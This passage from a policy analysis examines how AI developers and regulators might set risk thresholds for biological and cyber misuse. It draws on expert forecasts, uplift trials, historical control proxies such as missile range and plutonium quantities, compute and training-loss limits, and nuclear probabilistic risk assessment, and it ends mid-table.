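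Differences in wording could explain why Meta and Google reached different verdicts on similar models, even if both tolerate the same level of risk, because the two companies asked different questions. Wording cannot explain the gap in refusals on BioTIER, where every model received the same requests. That gap must come from what the companies believe about the danger, how much risk they will tolerate, what their customers need, or how well their safeguards work. Their published policies are not detailed enough to show which of these causes are responsible.

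## Whether risk estimates are good enough to set thresholds by

A company could publish its beliefs about attackers and still set bad thresholds if those beliefs were wrong. Defenders of robust rules expect these errors to be large, while advocates of derived thresholds think a rough estimate is better than none. Who is right depends on how large the errors are and on whether capability tests do any better.

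### How an error in one input moves the threshold

The developer with a tolerance of 50 added expected deaths a year sets its threshold at the point where N × p × (u − 1) × b × S equals 50. Without extra safeguards (b = 1), that means:

u = 1 + 50 ÷ (N × p × S)

In the invented example, p is 1% and S is 10,000. The table changes only N, the number of attempts a year.

| Attempts a year (N) | Threshold (u) | Attacker's chance of success at the threshold |
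|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.025 | 1.025% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.5% |
| 0.02 | 26 | 26% |
| 0.002 | None | – |

A developer that expects two attempts a year needs safeguards almost as soon as a model helps at all, while one that expects an attempt every 50 years can wait until a quarter of attempts would succeed. In the last row, even a model that made every attempt succeed would add only about 20 expected deaths a year, so no model could exceed the tolerance.

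Underestimating the number of attempts has very different consequences from overestimating it. Suppose the developer assumes 0.02 attempts a year and the true figure is 2. It could release a model with u = 25 without extra safeguards, and that model would add 4,800 expected deaths a year, almost 100 times the tolerance. If the developer makes the opposite mistake, it will put safeguards on models that add as little as half a death a year. That wastes money and may block useful research, but it doesn't directly cause deaths.

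### What forecasters say about epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They first answered without any assumption about AI, and then supposing that AI had gained one of 13 capabilities.

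The experts' median estimate of the risk was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers fixing problems in laboratory experiments. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus.

The experts then supposed that companies kept their model weights private and defended them against jailbreaks, and that major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The median fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, so the experts expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk:

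(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.89

In the formula, that is a b of about 0.1. An AI developer could not achieve this reduction alone, because part of it comes from a law about DNA sellers.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports similar results for the superforecasters in its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Groups with similar medians can still contain people who disagree widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a later survey that asked 77 people nearly the same question. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more.

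If every such epidemic killed 100,000 people, those three answers would mean 5, 300 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. A developer with a tolerance of 50 would then set its threshold at:

- u = 11, using the lower answer
- u = 1.17, using the median
- u = 1.05, using the higher answer

These thresholds are rough because the forecasts include laboratory accidents and an epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people. They still show that the disagreement in the invented example is no larger than that among real forecasters, half of whom fell outside this range.

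### Forecasts that met a result

Nobody can yet check a forecast of 0.3% a year, but some of the forecasts behind it have been tested against results. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's effect on biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had AI models available that summer, some without their biological safeguards. Parry and colleagues collected forecasts before the results were known. The table gives the share of novices who completed all three tasks.

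| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Forecast, median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Forecast, median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Every group expected AI to help, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, predicted the success rates least accurately.

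The result is uncertain because the percentages correspond to only five successes among 76 people and four among 77. A rough 95% range for the true ratio of success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, which includes the doubling that superforecasters expected. The trial is good evidence that forecasters overrated the novices, but it does not rule out that AI helped them substantially.

When 65 of the respondents answered again after seeing the trial's results, their median estimate for the epidemic fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their answer. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's answers too, so some of this agreement may be conformity.

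Forecasts of AI progress were wrong in the other direction. Most participants in the study by Williams and colleagues did not expect AI to match the virologists on the VCT until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. By the median expert's answers, the relevant risk was therefore already 1.5%, not 0.3%. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt the higher figure, because a model can do very well on a written test without helping a novice much in the lab.

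### From a test score to a probability

A developer that derives a threshold also has to judge how much a model with a given test score would help an attacker. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for the step of a cyberattack on a large company in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware. They told cybersecurity experts to assume the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. For each of five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench, the experts then estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its AI could solve. The tasks had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

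Their answers implied a chance of 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Much of the uncertainty came from a split between two discussion groups. On the fourth task, members of one group put the chance at 55–60%, and members of the other said 33%. The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The other group thought that benchmark puzzles are much tidier than real malware development, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

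The first group estimated that the model would add about 33 percentage points and the second estimated 8, a fourfold difference from the same score. By that stage the results came from only five people, because two others had misunderstood the question. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind would not help, and recommended tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift trials.

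### Models of whole cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies SaferAI's six-step method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In seven, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without useful AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the estimators gave narrower ranges with AI than the baseline had, which cut off the extreme losses and lowered the average. Because of this flaw in the method, the drop is not evidence that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

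Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. SaferAI approached 43 experts and nine took part. For the other scenarios, a language model simulated five experts. Where the two could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the humans', but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the figures were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The humans' average increase also lay above the middle half of their range, so a few extreme possibilities accounted for much of the total. The SaferAI team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

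Anterola and colleagues are just as cautious about their cyber model, which divides its $500 billion baseline among ten types of attack. For example, 80 million phishing attempts, a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success multiply to $80 billion. They say nobody should base a release decision on these inputs without independent validation.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) studies malware that spreads by itself and destroys or locks data. Two worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage. Both relied on exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, and Halstead and Righetti think developing such exploits is the hardest part of making a worm. They asked a panel of about 20 experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop one within three months,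 with no safeguards on the model. The panel's median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

The panel broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about the inputs, such as how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level hackers are. Their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because every participant had read a draft of the report. The forecasts of AI progress were again too slow. The median expert expected the capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. After Anthropic developed its Mythos model in 2026, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates appeared conservative.

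In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) found the data too incomplete to detect gradual increases caused by AI, although cybercrime is supposed to be the area where people can check risk models against data. An extra $100 billion, which some companies treat as severe harm, would be a 20% rise on the $500 billion baseline, which is their central estimate, but a 100% rise from the bottom of their range and a 10% rise from the top. Checking predictions against events, as Murray and colleagues propose, could therefore refute a false prediction of a tenfold rise, but probably not one of a 20% rise.

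### How wrong capability tests can be

Capability tests have errors too. Cybench tested eight models in 2024. Most solved some tasks that had taken the fastest humans less than 11 minutes, and none solved a harder one. The UK's AI Security Institute then gave several of the same models its own set of tools, and they reliably solved most tasks that had taken the fastest humans up to 32 minutes.

In the workshop run by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, the five people whose answers counted estimated a criminal group's chance of success at 27% on average for the 7-minute task and 36% for a 42-minute one. The gain from better tools falls between those two tasks, so it would have changed the estimate by less than nine points. Disagreement about what a score means had a larger effect, changing the estimate by 25 points on the fourth task.

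Other testing errors, such as those from a small computing budget or test questions the model saw in training, may be larger. A model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. Testers also have to decide whether a model must solve a task once or every time, and the workshop's experts made different assumptions about this.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Scores on Cybench rose from about 20% in early 2025 to about 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. Once models solve every task, neither the benchmark nor a risk estimate based on it can distinguish between them. Replacing a benchmark is more work for a developer that derives its thresholds from risk estimates, because experts must link the new scores to risk. In SaferAI's ransomware model, this step required 50 estimates from each expert.

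Test errors are easier to reduce than errors in risk estimates, because a developer can use better tools and make more attempts but cannot count future attackers. A derived threshold also needs a measurement of u, so it has all the errors of the capability test as well as those in N, p and S.

This comparison favours using tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't help decide where to set the threshold. A developer that could measure u perfectly would still have to choose between a threshold of 1.25 and one of 26, and the right choice depends on the same unknown number of attackers whether or not the developer writes down an estimate.

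### Changes and rankings instead of totals

Forecasters agree more about how much a capability would multiply the risk than about the risk itself. The table shows medians or central estimates for the yearly chance of an epidemic.

| Supposed capability | Source | Without it | With it | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists on the VCT | Williams and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
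| AI teaches 10% more science graduates to make a virus and helps plan attacks | Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 7 |
| The same | Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
| AI makes novices five times as successful in a repeat of the laboratory trial | Parry and colleagues | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2 |

The multiples run from 2 to 7, even though the capabilities differ. Individual answers about the total risk differed 200-fold between the lower and upper quartiles. The formula suggests why multiples might be steadier, since N, p and S cancel when one risk is divided by the other:

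risk with the model ÷ risk without it = 1 + (u − 1) × b

A developer could use this by stating a relative tolerance, such as an increase of no more than 25%. Its threshold would then be u = 1.25 whether it expected two attempts a year or one every 50 years. But a 25% increase means 50 extra deaths a year in the first case and half a death a year in the second, so the developer would not be capping the number of extra deaths. The cancellation also fails if the model leads more people to attempt attacks.

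Relative estimates can be unstable too. SaferAI's human and simulated experts differed tenfold in their estimates of the multiple, not of the total.

Rankings may be steadier still. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared panels of simulated experts with the two human groups from the Cybench workshop. Estimates ranged from 27% to 34% for the easiest task and from 38% to 82% for the hardest, but both humans and language models gave higher estimates for harder tasks. However, the human experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said they felt pushed to raise their answer each time, which weakens this evidence. In SaferAI's nine-scenario study, simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. Rankings can help a developer decide which scenario to study first, but they cannot show whether a risk exceeds a tolerance.

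### How precise an estimate has to be

A very uncertain estimate can still be good enough if every plausible value leads to the same decision. Righetti puts expected deaths from lone attackers without AI help at 146 to 35,000 a year. The table shows the thresholds this range implies for a strict and a loose risk tolerance, assuming no extra safeguards.

| Expected deaths a year without AI help | Threshold for a tolerance of 50 | Threshold for a tolerance of 2,000 |
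|---|---|---|
| 146 | 1.34 | 14.7 |
| 2,000 | 1.025 | 2 |
| 35,000 | 1.001 | 1.06 |

With a tolerance of 50, every estimate in the range implies adding safeguards as soon as a model gives any real help, so a better estimate would change little. With a tolerance of 2,000, the developer might need safeguards at once or not until a model made attackers almost 15 times as successful, and the estimate is too uncertain to determine which.

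The strict developer's conclusion depends on trusting Righetti's range. A quarter of Parry and colleagues' respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less. They would expect at most about five deaths a year, and would set the threshold for a tolerance of 50 at 11 or higher.

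## What earlier control lists and hazard lists show about proxies

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have also had to act without good risk estimates. They usually attached rules to a proxy for the risk, a property that inspectors could measure, such as a missile's range or the weight of plutonium in a building. Some of these proxies are decades old, so their history shows what happens to a proxy as the world changes, and whether it helps to have a written record of how regulators arrived at it.

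### Missile range and payload

In 1983 five Western governments began talks on how to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an interim agreement in 1985 defined a "nuclear-capable" missile as one that could deliver at least 500 kg to a range of 300 km or more. Seven governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement to restrain exports, in April 1987.

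Both numbers came from assumptions about a first-time nuclear power. Its simple early warhead would weigh about 500 kg, and its missile would have to fly roughly 300 km in a small theatre of war. The founders explained this without giving a calculation or estimating how likely anyone was to use such a missile.

The assumption about weight fails for chemical and biological weapons. In an overview of the regime, Ozga (1994) pointed out that their warheads fit on small rockets well below the 500 kg and 300 km limits. By then the members had widened their guidelines to cover delivery systems for all weapons of mass destruction. They kept the numerical limits and added a rule that a member should normally refuse to export any missile it judges the buyer intends to use to deliver such weapons. The new rule closed the gap but gave up the main advantage of the old one, because an engineer can measure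 range and payload but not a buyer's intentions.

Manufacturers also designed missiles with ranges and payloads just below the threshold of 300 km and 500 kg. The export version of Russia's Iskander missile has an advertised range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. It is hardly less dangerous than a missile at the threshold.

Large drones caused the opposite problem. The US Reaper exceeds both numbers, so the strictest export rules applied to it, even though it flies slowly and militaries use it mainly for surveillance and small strikes. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones that fly slower than 800 km/h more leniently. It reinterpreted the rules on its own because changing the text requires the agreement of all 35 members.

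The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* notes that the regime gets credit for slowing or stopping several missile programmes. Different range and payload thresholds might have worked as well, because much of the effect could come from the main exporters agreeing on any shared threshold.

### The speed of computers

The US government restricted exports of fast computers because they could help foreign militaries design nuclear weapons or break codes. From 1996, a company needed a licence to sell a machine faster than 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to a military buyer in any of about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. The limit rested on the assumptions that a machine's speed showed how useful it was to a military, and that these countries could not easily get the same speed elsewhere.

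Ordinary computers soon reached the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, as the first personal computer that the US government classed as a weapon. The government raised the limit five times in about three years:

| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
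| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, kept asking for the reasoning behind these figures. In 1998 it reviewed the university study the government had relied on for the 1996 limits. The study concluded that exports of such machines were becoming impossible to control, but the auditors found it gave no empirical evidence for this. The government had also asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with the computers, which the study did not provide.

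In December 2000 the auditors called the whole system ineffective because it assessed each machine separately, while a buyer could link many permitted computers into a cluster. A hundred machines at 1,900 MTOPS each, all legal under the 1996 limit, have a combined theoretical speed of 190,000 MTOPS. Two years later the auditors found that the government still had not properly justified the latest increase. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure better suited to machines with many processors.

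The auditors complained that the government had no written account of which military uses became possible at which speed, so nobody could tell whether 190,000 was a better limit than 85,000.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which it defines as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for material lost during processing. For separated plutonium, the IAEA aims to detect a missing significant quantity within about a month.

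The IAEA publishes the definition but no calculation showing how it arrived at 8 kg. Later information suggests the figure is too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has since declassified the statement that 4 kg is enough for one device. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer would need much less and that the figure for plutonium should be about 1 kg. The IAEA has kept its figure at 8 kg.

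Practical limits on inspection help to explain why. If a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles 8,000 kg a year and its operators can measure that to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. Accounting alone could not detect the loss of one bomb's worth. If a significant quantity were 1 kg, the same uncertainty would be 80 significant quantities. Inspectors would need many more visits, cameras and seals to meet their goal, or would have to admit that they could not meet it.

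Still, because the IAEA had published a definition of what the 8 kg figure was meant to represent, Cochran and Paine could argue that the figure was wrong.

### Hazard categories calculated from a dose

The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories by how much radioactive material they contain. Its 1992 standard gives a threshold for each material and shows how to calculate the thresholds. A building enters Category 2 if it holds enough material for an accident to give a person 100 metres away a dose of 1 rem, which is about what an average American receives from all sources in 19 months. US guidance on radiation emergencies begins to recommend that people shelter or evacuate at the same dose.

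For plutonium-239 the threshold is 900 grams. The calculation follows the plutonium from the building to the person's lungs:

900 g × 0.062 curies per gram ≈ 56 curies in the building

56 × 0.001 (share that becomes airborne) = 0.056 curies released

0.056 × 0.0001 (dilution in the air at 100 m) × 0.00035 (breathing rate) ≈ 2 billionths of a curie inhaled

2 billionths of a curie × 510 million rem per curie ≈ 1 rem

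Category 3 begins at 8.4 grams, calculated from a dose of 10 rem at 30 metres. A facility in Category 3 or above needs a detailed safety analysis, while one below it can follow simpler rules.

During the 1990s radiation scientists revised their models of how plutonium behaves in the body, and their estimate of the dose from inhaling one curie fell from about 510 million rem to about 185 million. Regulators could put the new figure into the same formula, with a slightly lower breathing rate, and obtain a threshold of about 2,600 grams without reconsidering how much risk was acceptable. In 2011 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs the weapons laboratories, raised the Category 2 threshold to 2,610 grams and the Category 3 threshold to 38.6 grams.

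As a result, a new laboratory building at Los Alamos could hold more than four times as much plutonium and stay below Category 3. Anyone who objected could see exactly what had changed and dispute the new dose figure or the choice of 1 rem.

The update was slow despite the derivation. The revised dose models were available by the mid-1990s, but the department did not issue a full revision of its standard until 2018. The formula also leaves out the probability of an accident, because it assumes a release and estimates how bad it would be. Nuclear power regulators estimate accident probabilities as well, but the hazard categories do not depend on them.

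### Lists without a number

Limits on quantity don't work for some hazards, such as dangerous bacteria, because a few cells can grow into billions. The United States instead keeps a list of "select agents", dangerous pathogens and toxins that laboratories may possess only if they register with the government and pass security checks. The list dates from a 1996 law, which Congress passed after a man with extremist links obtained plague bacteria by mail order. When deciding what to list, officials must consider how severely an agent affects health, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. The law does not assign weights to these factors, so two panels could apply them and produce different lists.

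Officials review the list at least every two years and have both added and removed pathogens. They added the 1918 influenza virus when government scientists rebuilt it in 2005. In 2024 they removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock, after researchers complained that the restrictions were slowing work on vaccines. Both changes needed only expert opinion, because the list has no formula to revise.

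A list of names does not easily cover things that nobody has named yet. In 2018 Canadian scientists described building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox was not on the list, but the same method might produce listed viruses.

Biosafety levels also rely on judgement. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe four levels of laboratory protection, each combining equipment, building design and working practices. The right level depends on the work as well as the organism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories could run routine tests on patient samples at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on this system.

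### Whether written derivations made updating easier

These histories suggest that a written derivation affects how well people can check a change to a number more than how often the number changes. How often it changed seems to have depended more on who had the power to change it.

| Proxy | What was written down | Who could change it | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile range and payload | Reasons in words | All member governments together | Numbers unchanged, scope widened |
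| Computer speed | A study that auditors found weak | The US president, after notifying Congress | Looser, 95-fold in six years |
| Significant quantity of plutonium | A definition | The IAEA and its member states | Unchanged |
| Plutonium in a building | A full calculation | One government department | Looser, about threefold |
| Select agents | Factors without weights | Two government departments | Both ways |

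The computer limit, which had the weakest justification, changed most often because one government controlled it and a large industry wanted it raised. The missile numbers have stayed the same for four decades because dozens of governments would have to agree on new ones.

Each time officials changed a number in these cases, they loosened the control. The few who benefit from a looser limit, such as computer makers or laboratories, know that they benefit and press for it, whereas a stricter limit mainly benefits people who will never learn that it protected them. The case for lowering the IAEA's figure has been public since 1995, but the figure has not been lowered.

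A derivation can counter this bias because the same formula would have produced a lower threshold if plutonium had turned out to be more harmful. But officials might not have adopted a lower threshold as readily, and the plutonium case did not test whether they would.

Five cases cannot settle the question. The proxy with a full derivation concerned ordinary physics and belonged to a single department, so its orderly update may owe more to those facts than to the derivation. Plutonium dust behaves the same way whatever the threshold is, whereas a terrorist can look for ways around a rule. Governments may also have had secret calculations behind the missile and bomb-material figures. No one knows how many attacks or accidents would have happened under other numbers, so the cases show how the proxies fared over time but not how much harm they prevented.

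### The compute lines in AI law

Lawmakers who wanted to regulate the most capable AI models chose training compute as their proxy. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same figure to define a "frontier model".

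The thresholds reflect a guess about which generation of models would be dangerous. Public estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The European threshold was about half that figure, and the American one was about five times it. Neither came with a calculation linking it to an amount of harm.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than any other factor to recent progress, and that public estimates of the models' training compute were typically too high.

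His statement covers most of the year's models, but not all of them. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, thought that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably exceeded 10²⁶.

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were therefore not frontier models under California's definition. The law still covers Anthropic if any of its models exceeded the line, and Anthropic publishes a safety framework and system cards in any case. But a less cautious developer could build an equally capable model below the line, and the law would not require it to publish anything about that model. The EU's lower line covers more models, though Kaplan added that many of Anthropic's had used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, without giving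 figures for each.

A small calculation shows how quickly a compute line can become outdated. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would then need this much three years later:

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

The government had to raise its fixed limit on computer exports because faster hardware pushed harmless desktops over it. A compute threshold for models has the opposite problem. Lawmakers would have to lower it every year to keep catching models of the same ability, against the wishes of the developers it would newly cover.

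The European Commission can change the EU's line without a new act of parliament, and it can also designate individual models below the line. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to revise the state's definition, but the legislature would have to pass any change. Without a written derivation, officials can't use Kaplan's disclosure to calculate a new line, so they must decide again what the line is for. It should fall if lawmakers meant it to catch models above a certain ability, but it could stay where it is if they meant it to cover only the few companies with the largest budgets.

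The disclosure also affects proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring the large computing clusters a dangerous model would need. backslashN worried that if frontier models need fewer operations than people had assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough, or may already be.

### Training loss as a replacement

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

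Loss, unlike compute, reflects improvements in algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher who thought loss a much better measure than compute alone for this reason. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees this and other drawbacks to using it as a limit.

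Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other ways of slowing development. They note that a developer could cheat by, for instance, training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be high. Similarly, a missile with a range of 280 km stays just under the 300 km threshold in missile export controls.

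Pachocki acknowledged that loss is detached from evaluations that developers can act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go. A limit on loss would therefore have the same problem as a limit on compute. Developers could measure loss precisely, but no one has worked out how much danger comes with a given value.

### A proposal for AI hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an American policy outline that names no sponsor or author, starts from nuclear and biological precedents. It calls for a common scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards at each level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against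 real incidents and publish it within six months, along with a plan to implement it.

Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to the models and check that the safeguards match the hazard level. For AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, the outline also proposes independent testing before use, and penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks.

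The outline takes both the Department of Energy's hazard categories and the CDC's biosafety levels as models. Officials calculate a hazard category from a dose, while experts assign a biosafety level by judgement. The outline doesn't specify which method the agencies should use for AI.

Agencies that followed the nuclear method would need an equivalent of 1 rem at 100 metres. One feature of that method would help them. Because the hazard categories assume that an accident has happened, an AI version could assume that an attack is under way and leave out N, the number of attempts a year, which is one of the hardest inputs to estimate. Suppose the agencies chose a criterion of 50 added expected deaths per attempt, without safeguards. With the invented values from earlier, a 1% chance of success without AI and 10,000 deaths per success, the threshold would be:

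0.01 × (u − 1) × 10,000 = 50, so u = 1.5

A regulator who expects two attempts a year and one who expects an attempt every 50 years could agree on this threshold, but they would still need to agree on the chance of success without AI. If that chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, the threshold would rise to u = 6. The nuclear formula doesn't have this problem, because scientists can measure how fast people breathe and how plutonium dust spreads.

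Leaving out N would also work badly for common crimes. In the cyber model of Anterola and colleagues, criminals make 80 million phishing attempts in the baseline year. An AI model that added $100 of expected damage to each attempt would add $8 billion a year, yet it would count as harmless under a per-attempt criterion. The agencies would need a yearly limit for cybercrime and a per-attempt limit for rare, catastrophic attacks.

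Six months is very little time for this work, because one of SaferAI's risk models can take experts a month and covers only one scenario. Levels based on expert judgement, like those for pathogens, would be faster to write. Examiners could then check whether a model fits a level's description, but a company that disputed the level would have no calculation to challenge, and the agencies would have none to update.

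## Whether explicit risk numbers changed decisions in other industries

Calculating a hazard level can take experts months, and the effort is worthwhile only if the result changes what people do. Nuclear regulators, NASA and the US agencies that write health and safety rules have put numbers on risks they had previously judged by rules or experience. The numbers sometimes changed their decisions, but at other times officials ignored them or altered them to suit a decision they had already made.

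### Early estimates for nuclear reactors

For decades, US regulators judged reactor safety without probabilities. Designers listed the accidents that engineers considered credible, such as a burst cooling pipe, and showed that the plant could withstand each one. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes several failed attempts to estimate likelihoods. In 1957, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, studied the worst possible accident, and some experts refused to give a probability because any figure would suggest that it could be known.

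In 1965 the commission updated the study and found that newer, larger reactors could do even more harm. It hired a contractor to estimate the probability of such an accident. The estimates ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lowest estimate, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The commission did not believe the estimates and did not publish the update.

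The commission blamed much of the error on failures with a shared cause. Suppose that a plant has two backup pumps and each fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. But if one failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that affects both pumps, they fail together about once in 10,000:

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

An AI developer that multiplied the failure rates of several safeguards could make the same error, because one jailbreak might get past all of them.

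### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the unpublished update. The commission refused, but promised a new study. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, led a team of more than 50 people, and the NRC published their Reactor Safety Study in October 1975. The team used fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures, and estimated how often each failure happens.

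The results changed how experts ranked the dangers. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, but the team found that small leaks, operator errors and power cuts mattered more. Serious accidents looked more frequent than experts had assumed, but most looked less harmful.

The estimate of total risk caused more trouble than the ranking. The commission's chairman had told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice in draw poker. In 1978 an outside panel under the physicist Hal Lewis praised the team's method but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty, and that the summary claimed too much for a study of only two reactors. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against uncritical use of absolute risk figures. According to an NRC history page, a later NRC director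 recalled "a chilling effect on the staff".

Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Equipment failures led to a small leak, which the operators misread. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks as a route to core damage, although they had studied a different reactor design and had not predicted that exact sequence. The accident restored the study's reputation.

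The effect of the numbers is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the accident. The NRC had the new ranking for more than three years before Three Mile Island, and six months before the accident the Lewis panel criticised the agency's research on small leaks and human error.

### A rule that followed from the estimates

Rasmussen's team had also found that a station blackout could be an important source of risk. In a blackout, a plant loses both its outside electricity supply and its emergency generators, and the core may melt if the power stays off too long. The NRC listed this as an unresolved safety issue in 1980, commissioned more studies and issued a rule in 1988. *Dark and Dangerous*, a blog post by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, blames the delay on strenuous industry objections.

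The rule required each plant to be able to cool its reactor through a blackout for a set time, in practice four or eight hours, rather than to keep its risk below a limit. The time depended on how many backup power sources the plant had, how reliable they were, how often the site lost outside power and how long repairs would probably take. The NRC had identified these factors by estimating the risk. This is close to the approach that Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI, because the NRC used risk estimates to set a requirement that inspectors could check without redoing the estimates.

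The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (2003) compares the agency's forecasts with the results. The last row of this table follows from the two above it. A person-rem is a radiation dose of 1 rem to one person.

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
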